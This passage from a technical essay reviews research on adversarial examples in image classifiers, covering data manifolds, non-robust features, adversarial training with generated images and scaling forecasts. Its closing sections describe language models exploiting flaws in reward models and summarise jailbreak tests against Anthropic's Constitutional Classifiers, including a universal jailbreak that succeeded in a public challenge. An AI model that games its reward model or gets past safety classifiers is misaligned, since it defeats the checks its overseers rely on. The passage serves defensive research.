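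Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks. This is because a network's output changes continuously with its input, so a network that assigns a class more than 90% confidence on one image does the same for every image in some small ball around it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread.

The result also depends on where the search starts. In the standard network, the search hardly had to move, so the samples were almost the same as the starting noise, and pure noise has a participation ratio of about 3,072. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects that nearly every noise image is very close to an image the network confidently classifies as "cat" and to another it confidently classifies as "truck". This still supports the premise, because searches that started from photographs had to move slightly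 less far than those that started from noise.

### What the trend across networks can show

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become robust unless its perceptual manifolds shrink to about the dimension of natural images. If so, more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, clearly fell as robustness increased, to about 250 for the most robust. The ℓ2 distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose with robustness, from almost zero to about 24.

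The prediction could have failed, since nobody had trained these networks to have small perceptual manifolds. But the correlation doesn't establish that shrinking the manifold causes robustness, because adversarial training might produce both separately. A better test would be to shrink the manifold by some other method and see whether robust accuracy rises.

Some details don't fit a strict version of the hypothesis. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. A network can therefore be substantially robust even when the perceptual manifold of at least one class is about as spread out as in a network with no robustness.

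The toy model that Salvatore and colleagues use to explain the trend also suggests that most of the benefit of reducing the perceptual manifold's dimension comes by the time it reaches 250. The model treats the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a random position. Unless the ellipsoid is small, its average squared distance from a random image is roughly (3,072 − d)/6. Reducing d from 3,060 to 250 increases this average from 2 to 470, but reducing it further to 20 increases the average only to 509. If the toy model is right, the difference between 250 and 20 dimensions can't explain much of the remaining vulnerability.

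The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also makes the comparison between networks uneven. Standard networks often classify test images with at least 95% confidence, but robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on the images they classify correctly. The perceptual manifold of a robust network therefore leaves out most real photographs of the class.

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that multiplies all the weights in a network's last layer by the same positive number. This changes the network's confidence but not which class scores highest for any input, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. Its perceptual manifolds, however, grow or shrink with its confidence, so their size at a fixed threshold can't be what determines robust accuracy.

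The trend is evidence against the premise that nothing constrains a model's behavior on inputs far from its training data. Adversarial training uses only images within a small distance of photographs, but it also moved the regions where the model is confident away from random noise, which resembles nothing in the training set.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues were testing a common belief that a network is more robust if its loss is *flat*, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect it. For a single input, their measure of the opposite property, sharpness, is

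$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \;\sum_j \hat{y}_j(1-\hat{y}_j)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2$$

where w is the last layer's weights, φ is the list of numbers that layer receives, and ŷ_j is the probability the network gives to class j. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure.

Walter and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and recorded the sharpness at each step. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss levelled off at a high value. The attacked images ended up in broad, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley".

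The flatness is not very surprising, because an attack that maximises the loss drives the probability of a wrong class towards 1, where the formula gives a sharpness near zero. The more informative findings are that such regions begin so close to ordinary photographs and that an attack can keep going inside them. These findings agree with the broad stretches of wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues found, and are further evidence against the fine pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. They also mean that local stability is no sign of a correct answer. But the experiment did not measure how much training data lay near these regions.

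### Test images far from the training set

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how sparse the training data are around each test image. Adversarial training protects small balls around the training images, so they expected it to work less well on test images far from all of them. Because straight-line distance between pixels is a poor guide to how similar two photographs are, they compared images using the outputs of one of a network's later layers. For each test image, they averaged the distance to the five nearest training images.

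On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of small pictures of clothes), attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often as this distance grew. On CIFAR-10, they made the network misclassify 37.9% of the images it had classified correctly, mostly the more distant ones. The pattern was much the same whether the distances were computed with an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

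The correlation has the same weakness as the one Park and colleagues found for empty decision regions, because the distant images may simply be unusual pictures that look a little like another class.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to move images into sparse regions by lowering the contrast of MNIST digits and sometimes adding a grey background. The digits remained perfectly readable, and the network's accuracy on unattacked images stayed at about 98%. But at the usual perturbation limit of 0.3, reducing the contrast by a tenth raised the attack's success rate from 9.7% to 75.2%, and reducing it by three tenths raised the rate to 98.6%.

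Part of this increase arises because lower contrast brings black and white closer together, so a change of the same size has more effect. At 70% contrast, a change of 0.35 is enough to turn any digit into a plain grey square. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results with the budget reduced in the same proportion as the contrast. The success rates were then 15.2% and 82.45%, so the smaller reduction in contrast did little harm, but the larger one still removed most of the network's robustness.

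They call these altered digits *blind spots*, meaning natural inputs in a part of the data manifold that the training set doesn't cover. But altering the digits barely changed their distance from the training set, so by the study's own measure they were not in a noticeably sparser region.

A simpler explanation may be that the network learned to round each pixel to black or white, the shortcut that Schmidt and colleagues built into a network for MNIST. Rounding removes the effect of small changes to a pixel, but lower contrast moves pixels closer to the rounding threshold, so a smaller change can push them across it. If the network learned this rule, the lack of low-contrast digits in the training set is still part of the cause, because training on them would have penalised the rule. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that robustness can fail to carry over to slightly different images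 even when accuracy does.

### Adversarial changes that contain real information

If adversarial examples came only from arbitrary behaviour in places that training never reached, the changes an attacker makes should contain nothing true about the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with CIFAR-10:

1. They took each training image and picked a new class for it at random.
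2. They made a small adversarial change, so that an ordinary network assigned the image to the new class.
3. They replaced the image's correct label with the new class.
4. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on normal, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network of the same design trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

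In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what a person sees in these images would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The fresh network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the faint adversarial changes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely on *non-robust features*. A feature here is any number f(x) that one can calculate from an input, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

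$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

A non-robust feature indicates the correct label on average, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training does not penalize such features, because they lower the loss as well as any others do.

Unlike leftover random weights, this explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second version of the relabelled data. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from this data.

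One objection is that the adversarial changes may also have added a trace of robust features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the first version and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the accuracy in the second version, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran demonstrated a more serious limitation by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

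Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features don't explain why the perceptual manifolds of robust networks shrink. They have a point, because ignoring a feature doesn't make a network's confident set smaller; the set can extend freely in that feature's direction. But this shows only that adversarial training does more than remove features.

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that much of a network's fragility comes from what it learned from the data, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples lie where data are plentiful. A photograph of a dog with a faint cat-like pattern added could still be an image that no camera would take.

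### Sixty-six million squiggles

Nobody can use photographs to settle whether adversarial examples lie where training data are sparse, because nobody knows exactly where the data manifold of photographs is. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore uses a dataset built to have a known manifold. A program turns a list of 1,200 random numbers into a curve and draws it as a 60 × 60 pixel image. The task is to say whether the curve crosses itself, and the program can calculate the right answer for any curve.

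This gave them practically unlimited data. They trained a network on about 66 million images, using each once, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. Accuracy was 97.95% with 2 million images and only 89.35% with about 33,000.

The first attack on the network changed the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, this is less than one step out of 255 per pixel. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. The second attack changed the 1,200 numbers behind the curve, so every image it produced was a genuine squiggle. The program recalculated the right answer after each attack. At its most effective strength, this attack left accuracy at 94.8%.

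The errors also differed in how close they were to the true boundary between the classes. Slightly more than half of the network's ordinary mistakes were on curves very close to it, though only 6% of all curves were that close. A typical example is a curve with a self-crossing so small that people might miss it too. The second attack's errors also tended to be close to the boundary. The pixel attack worked almost everywhere, including on curves with one large, obvious loop.

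Training on a vast amount of data had therefore made the network accurate and fairly robust on the data manifold, but it had very little robustness just off the manifold. This is the best evidence that the empty space around the manifold matters, and it counts against the idea that adversarial examples come mainly from gaps in the coverage of natural images. The 94.8% is only an upper bound, since searching through the curve-drawing program may be harder than searching through pixels, but the gap between 94.8% and 12.86% is very large.

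Kindermans and Staats checked the explanation by training another network on squiggles with random noise added to the pixels, which gave it examples off the manifold. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84%. For images of 120 × 120 pixels, with the attack's budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%. They don't expect this training to scale indefinitely, because the space around the manifold grows so quickly with the number of pixels, and they note that earlier work found noise much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

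### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

The second attack on the squiggles found some errors, so adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele reported this in 2018. They trained generative models to approximate the manifolds of several image collections and searched along them for adversarial examples. Because such approximations are imperfect, they also used synthetic images with a known manifold. Most ordinary adversarial examples were off the manifold, but the researchers still found mistakes when they searched only on it.

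Stutz and colleagues regarded these mistakes as ordinary test errors found by deliberate search. If so, they should become rarer as a network becomes more accurate. The results on the squiggles fit this view. With the larger images, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the attack along the manifold reduced it only to 98.62%. Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar connection between error rates and adversarial examples on the manifold for data on a sphere, though in that setting even very rare errors are close to most inputs.

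*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) seems to be evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie mainly off the manifold of natural images. It approximated the manifold in two ways and found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, even against adversarially trained networks. This result depends on how good the approximations are and how far each attack may move an image. For synthetic data, the paper also proves that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. If the same is true of photographs, adversarially trained networks may have a different weakness from ordinary ones, and gaps in the coverage of natural images may matter more for them.

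### Boundaries that lean towards the data

A network can separate two classes almost perfectly and still have its decision boundary very close to both. Tanay and Griffin explained this with an analogy. Suppose the data lie on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left half and the other on the right, and the classifier's boundary is a flat board that cuts through the sheet along the line between them. An upright board is far from most of the points. A board that leans over until it almost touches the paper cuts the sheet along the same line, so it gives every point on the sheet the same label as the upright board does. But it passes just above one class and just below the other, so a small step off the paper can cross it.

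Real data are never perfectly flat, so leaning the board changes a few labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for data that follow a bell curve with variance v along the sheet and a much smaller variance v_z perpendicular to it. If the boundary's angle from upright increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of points that change label is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

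If v is a million times v_z, leaning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. Test accuracy would hardly change. The leftover weights described earlier are the extreme case, in which the data don't vary at all in some directions and leaning the boundary changes none of their labels.

Tanay and Griffin proposed this explanation to replace the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. To show that a linear classifier with many inputs needn't have adversarial examples, they made images of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half was noise and the right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Its answer changed only if the shade of the right half changed visibly, which would also change a person's answer.

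They also distinguish two reasons a boundary may lean. A low-variance direction may contain useful information, in which case making the boundary upright would reduce accuracy. Or the boundary may lean further than the most accurate one, usually because the classifier has overfitted its training examples. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a suitable penalty on large weights prevented this excess lean.

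### Combining the explanations

That distinction lets us combine most of these accounts. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are a reason of the first kind, since networks rely on faint patterns that do help to classify photographs. These features probably lie in the faint directions that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10. The squiggles probably illustrate the second kind. The same program draws both classes, so the images are unlikely to contain a faint clue to the class, yet the boundary passed very close to almost every image. In both cases the attacker leaves the data manifold in a direction where natural images hardly vary, and soon reaches one of the broad regions where the network is confidently wrong.

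Each account still explains something that the others don't. Only shared features explain why a network can learn to recognize real cats from altered images of dogs. The absence of data off the manifold explains why random noise helped against pixel attacks and 66 million examples didn't. Gaps in the coverage of the manifold are the most natural explanation for the low-contrast digits, which are still valid digits, though the distance measurements don't support this explanation. The size of the perceptual manifold describes how far the confident regions extend but not what produced them.

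Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training works by undoing the decision boundary's tilt relative to the data manifold. This would explain their finding that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the manifold. If the conjecture is right, adversarial training should also reduce accuracy where the tilt had captured useful information, but not where the boundary had only tilted into regions without data.

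The third premise is therefore true for ordinary networks at the usual perturbation budgets. Almost every natural image has misclassified inputs very close to it, mostly off the data manifold. Attacks succeed there partly because sparse data left the network unconstrained, and partly because the network learned to respond to faint patterns. More examples of the same kind would not remove the second cause, since those patterns would still predict the label.

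## Filling sparse regions with more training data

The last premise of the argument for impossibility is that neither more data nor detection can remove the bad inputs. Adding ordinary photographs would leave many of them in place, but developers can also create training images that no camera would take, in the regions where the network makes mistakes.

### Random noise

The simplest way to make such images is to add random noise to photographs. For a linear model, a short calculation gives the effect exactly. The model outputs w·x, and its loss is the squared difference between that output and the label y. Let n be a list of independent random numbers, one for each input value, with mean zero and variance s². The average loss over the noise is

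$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\right] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The noise changes the output by w·n, which is zero on average, so the cross term in the squared error disappears. The average of (w·n)² is s² times the sum of the squared weights, so training on noisy images is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

A leftover weight multiplies an input value that the data never use, so it has no effect on the first term and only the penalty changes it. Each training step of size η multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηs² on average, which drives it towards zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 acts like weight decay about four times as strong as in the earlier example. It shrinks the leftover weights 78-fold in about 22,000 steps, or 57 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 220 passes with the earlier weight decay.

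The penalty also shrinks weights on directions in which the data vary. If the inputs vary independently along perpendicular directions, noise multiplies the best weight for a direction with variance v by v/(v + s²). Directions in which photographs vary much more than the noise keep nearly all their weight, while a direction with a tenth of the noise's variance keeps only an eleventh of its weight. Noise therefore suppresses faint patterns that predict the label, which reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

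The result is weaker for deep networks. For small noise, a similar calculation gives a penalty on the squared slope of the network's output at each training example, plus a curvature term that is small wherever the network fits the example well. This constrains the network only right next to its training examples, so its output can still change sharply a little further away, or near a photograph that was not in the training set. Stronger noise covers a larger region around each example, but it controls only the average loss over that region, which can be low even if the network fails at the point an attacker looks for.

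### The worst change instead of a random one

Adversarial training looks for that point. For the same linear model, the largest loss within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is

$$\left(\lvert w\cdot x-y\rvert + \varepsilon\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert\right)^2$$

The effects of random noise on the model's output mostly cancel out, but the effects of a worst-case change all add up. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with 3,052 unused input values, fits a training image perfectly. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 adds about 0.001 to the loss through the weights on those unused values. The worst change of size 8/255 adds about 1.9, nearly 2,000 times as much, so training on worst-case changes pushes much more strongly toward removing those weights.

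Adversarial training takes more computing time because each training step includes an attack, typically with ten steps of its own. Strictly speaking, the protection applies only to the ball around each training image.

### Balls around the examples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that those balls cover far too little. They let the attacker move any point on the data manifold by up to ε in straight-line distance. A robust classifier must then be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only a few.

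They proved that if the manifold has k dimensions, the input space has d, and the training set is X, then the balls fill at most this share of the tube:

$$\frac{|X|\; V_d\; \varepsilon^{d}}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)\; V_{d-k}\; \varepsilon^{d-k}}$$

Here |X| is the number of examples, vol_k(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and V_j is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in j dimensions. The numerator is the combined volume of the balls if none of them overlap, and the denominator is the least volume the tube can have. For a fixed number of examples, the share approaches zero as the number of off-manifold dimensions, d − k, grows.

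Suppose the manifold is a flat 20-dimensional sheet in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and a developer has a grid of examples so dense that every point on the sheet is within ε of one. This is far more data than anyone has. The balls then cover the entire sheet, but by this bound they fill only about 10^−20 of the tube. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so a typical point in the tube is almost a full ε away from the sheet. An example's ball contains that point only if the example is almost directly below it, within about 0.03ε along the sheet.

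Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared two learners on a pair of parallel sheets, one for each class. The first is guaranteed to be right only inside balls around the training examples that reach halfway to the other sheet. The second gives each input the label of the nearest training example. For k-dimensional sheets, the first learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the second to be robust everywhere in the tube, or about 1,000 times as many when k is 20. The nearest-neighbour rule needs fewer because it extends each example's label straight out from the sheet, well beyond the ball.

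The objection wrongly assumes that a network may do anything outside the balls. Very few CIFAR-10 test images are within 8/255 of a training image, so a network that was right only inside the balls would have almost no robust accuracy on the test set. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 46%. But the objection has some merit, since an adversarially trained network can fit its training images almost perfectly under attack and still fail on half of the attacked test images. Robustness spreads beyond the balls, though much less reliably than ordinary accuracy does. Training on more balls is one way to make it spread more reliably.

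### Altered and generated images

Developers have long enlarged training sets by altering images, for example by flipping or cropping them, but for years anything beyond the simplest alterations did little for adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, traced the problem to *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. On their own, stronger alterations prevent the fall without raising the peak accuracy on test images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the same alterations raise the peak when the final network uses a running average of the parameters from many training steps.

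The best alteration was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. The researchers also tried images from a *diffusion model*, which starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. This model was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier. For comparison, they used 500,000 real photographs from another collection.

To see where the added images lay, they took 10,000 of each kind and found each image's nearest neighbour among the CIFAR-10 training images, the CIFAR-10 test images and the other added images. They measured distance with a neural network that approximates how similar two pictures look to people. The robust accuracies are for a large network at 8/255.

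| Added images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 60.1% |
| 1 million from the diffusion model | 21.8% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| 500,000 real photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 65.9% |

CutMix images stay close to the photographs they came from, whereas the diffusion model's images are about as likely to resemble a test image as a training image, so they fill gaps between the training examples. Two other generators produced images that mostly resembled each other, and they raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network by only 1.6 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the diffusion model. These results fit the idea that coverage of the manifold matters, though they compare only a few methods. Training the large network on both CutMix and diffusion images gave a robust accuracy of 64.2%.

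Real photographs still worked better than twice as many generated ones. But for the smaller network, training only on the million generated images gave higher robust accuracy than training only on the 50,000 originals.

### How a generator can help without new data

That result is puzzling because the generator was trained only on those 50,000 originals, so it can't add information about cats and trucks that they don't contain. Schmidt and colleagues proved their lower bound on the number of examples for every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 images had contained too little information for higher robust accuracy, generated images could not have raised it.

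So the original training data must have contained information that the earlier networks failed to use. The procedure in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) suggests how this can happen. It trains a generator and an ordinary, fragile classifier on the original images. The generator then produces new images, the fragile classifier labels them, and the robust classifier trains on both sets. Labelling unattacked images is easier than classifying robustly, and an ordinary network does it well with 50,000 examples. It can therefore label as many new images as the generator produces, and adversarial training then extends each label to a ball around the image.

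The generator also adds assumptions about how photographs vary, which come from its design and training and let it produce plausible images between the ones it has seen. If those assumptions are good, its images are a better guide to the manifold than the original examples alone. Millions of images are also harder for the robust classifier to memorise than 50,000, and training on the diffusion images did stop robust overfitting.

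Images from better generators improve robustness more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the older diffusion model with a newer one, whose images look the same to people but match the statistics of real photographs more closely. A large network trained with 50 million of the newer images reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.11% for the same design trained with 100 million older ones. A smaller network did as well with 1 million new images as an earlier one had with 100 million old ones. This last comparison exaggerates the effect of image quality, because Wang, Pang and colleagues also specified the class of each generated image and used an ordinary classifier to select the best fifth of 5 million images.

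The results on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, separate the two possible sources of improvement. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from outside data that reached the classifier through the generator. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator might have been trained on some of the test pictures.

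*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on images generated by a diffusion model and also trains them to match the model's internal representations of images. It reports consistent gains across datasets.

### What a billion times more computing would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked and ordinary test images:

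$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. B and E fall as the generated images get closer to real ones.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train their best network on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71%.

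Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics chips of 2024.

The forecast of 10^30 operations is four billion times the compute of the largest runs behind the fit, which used about 2.5 × 10^20 operations by the paper's own formula. Over that range, a small error in an exponent would change the forecast enormously. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one recipe for adversarial training. It is good evidence that this recipe won't reach 90% by scale alone, but little evidence about recipes that nobody has tried. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

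### Attacks that change the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the remaining errors were really errors. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those images, and an image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In about 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In the others, nobody could clearly see anything.

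Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the images that the attack made invalid raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

This qualifies the claim that changes of 8/255 are too small to alter what a picture shows. The claim seems right for attacks on ordinary networks, because those attacks exploit patterns that people don't notice. A robust network doesn't use many of those patterns, so an attacker has to change something that people use too. Perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark may therefore be strictly impossible, because some attacked images no longer match their original label.

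The 90% for people and the 90% in the forecast could agree by chance, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from three raters who worked on the study. It doesn't measure people's own robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the images that would fool people most. The invalid images were also the ones that fooled this particular network, whereas the forecast is about networks that nobody has trained.

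### The best results in late 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, at 75.28%, has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, plus a step that damps small variations in the network's internal signals. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a survey, still describes the 2024 network trained with 300 million generated images as the state of the art. Progress on this benchmark has slowed or stopped, perhaps partly because researchers have moved on to other problems.

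In November 2026, *DIGN* (2026) reported a higher figure, 76.11% under AutoAttack, for a defence that adds noise. This is weak evidence of a new record, because noise can make AutoAttack badly overestimate a defence's robustness, as it did with the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence.

On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best network has 62.12% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a weaker attack, then trained briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. The network reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. They increased both the data and the size of the network, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

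Robustness remains harder to achieve on datasets with many classes. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, is 44.78%. Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unattacked images. According to Bunzel, the leading CIFAR-10 entry classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary network classifies 99.5% correctly. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%.

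Training on generated images also improves networks with certified robustness, by up to 8 points according to *Lipschitz Thinking*. The survey cites the slow gains that Prach and Lampert measured as a reason to doubt that the method can scale indefinitely.

### Changes that training did not include

All these figures are for the kind of attack that the networks trained against. An attacker can choose another kind, and there is a geometric reason to expect the networks to do worse against it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell considered two spheres with the same centre, like those of Gilmer and colleagues, and found that no single boundary between them is best against both attacks measured by straight-line distance and attacks measured by the ℓ∞ norm. For straight-line distance, the best boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. For the ℓ∞ norm, it has a different shape and comes much closer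 to the inner sphere in places. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their formula puts the ℓ∞ boundary within 0.033 of the inner sphere at some points, while the halfway sphere is 0.15 away everywhere.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a test of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that changed a few pixels by any amount. They argue that the network did exactly what it was trained to do, whereas other researchers had attributed the failures to overfitting.

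The large ImageNet network is a more encouraging case. It was trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was almost the same, 70.4%, under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, which is enough to switch four colour values from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and so allows 75 such switches. Earlier networks with ℓ∞ training scored about 14 points lower against the ℓ2 attacks and 13 points lower against the ℓ1 attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, also found that some changes to a network's design and training helped more against unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than against the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

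Robustness carries over much less well to changes confined to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets an attacker change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 7.4% accuracy, and one trained against ℓ2 changes kept 6.2%. A smaller network trained against changes to a few pixels kept 31.9%.

Training therefore fills in some regions it never visited, but mainly those that an attacker reaches by changes similar to the ones in training. A developer who knows about another kind of change can train against that too, but it is hard to list every kind in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues slightly lowered the contrast of images of digits, which isn't itself an attack, and this removed most of a network's robustness.

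### Reward models

The problem of unlisted changes is much worse for language systems. Text has no natural equivalent of the ε-ball, because an attacker can rewrite an entire prompt without changing its meaning. Developers instead search for inputs on which a model fails and add them to its training data.

One use of extra training data is in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that further training can push the language model towards higher scores. That training acts as an attack on the reward model because it rewards any answer that scores well, even a bad one. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers that people have compared, so many kinds of answer are missing from its training data.

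Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to produce low-quality answers that are unlike the reward model's training data but that the reward model scores highly. The developers add these answers to the training data as bad examples and retrain the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues found failures in large, leading reward models this way, and language models trained more stably against the retrained versions.

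REFORM, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, uses the reward model itself, rather than a separate attacker, to find answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The reward model steers a language model towards these answers word by word, and is then trained on them. In tests on two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, this improved robustness without making the reward model worse at scoring ordinary answers.

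Both methods repair the failures that their searches can find. A search that starts from the reward model's scores may miss failures that a different search would reach. Similarly, Go programs retrained against known attacks still lost to new ones.

### Safety classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, use generated data on a larger scale. They are separate models that check the prompts sent to a chatbot and its answers, and block those that would help someone with, for example, chemical weapons. The developers list what is allowed and what isn't. A language model turns the list into a large set of example prompts and answers, and other programs rewrite them in different languages and styles. The set also includes many harmless requests so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

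Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer questions it should refuse. Without the classifiers, 86% of the jailbreaks worked, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the chatbot by about 24%. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

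The 4.4% figure probably understates how often determined attackers would succeed, because a language model wrote both the training examples and the test prompts. A public challenge in February 2025 was a better test of how well the training carries over to new kinds of attack. Several hundred people tried to get the system to answer eight forbidden questions, and four of them succeeded on all eight. One of the four used a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

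A successor system from January 2026 judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it, and uses the chatbot's internal signals for a first check that takes little compute. Anthropic reported that the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Developers could therefore largely solve the problem of false refusals with better training data and design. There is no comparable figure for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

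## Using data density to flag unfamiliar inputs

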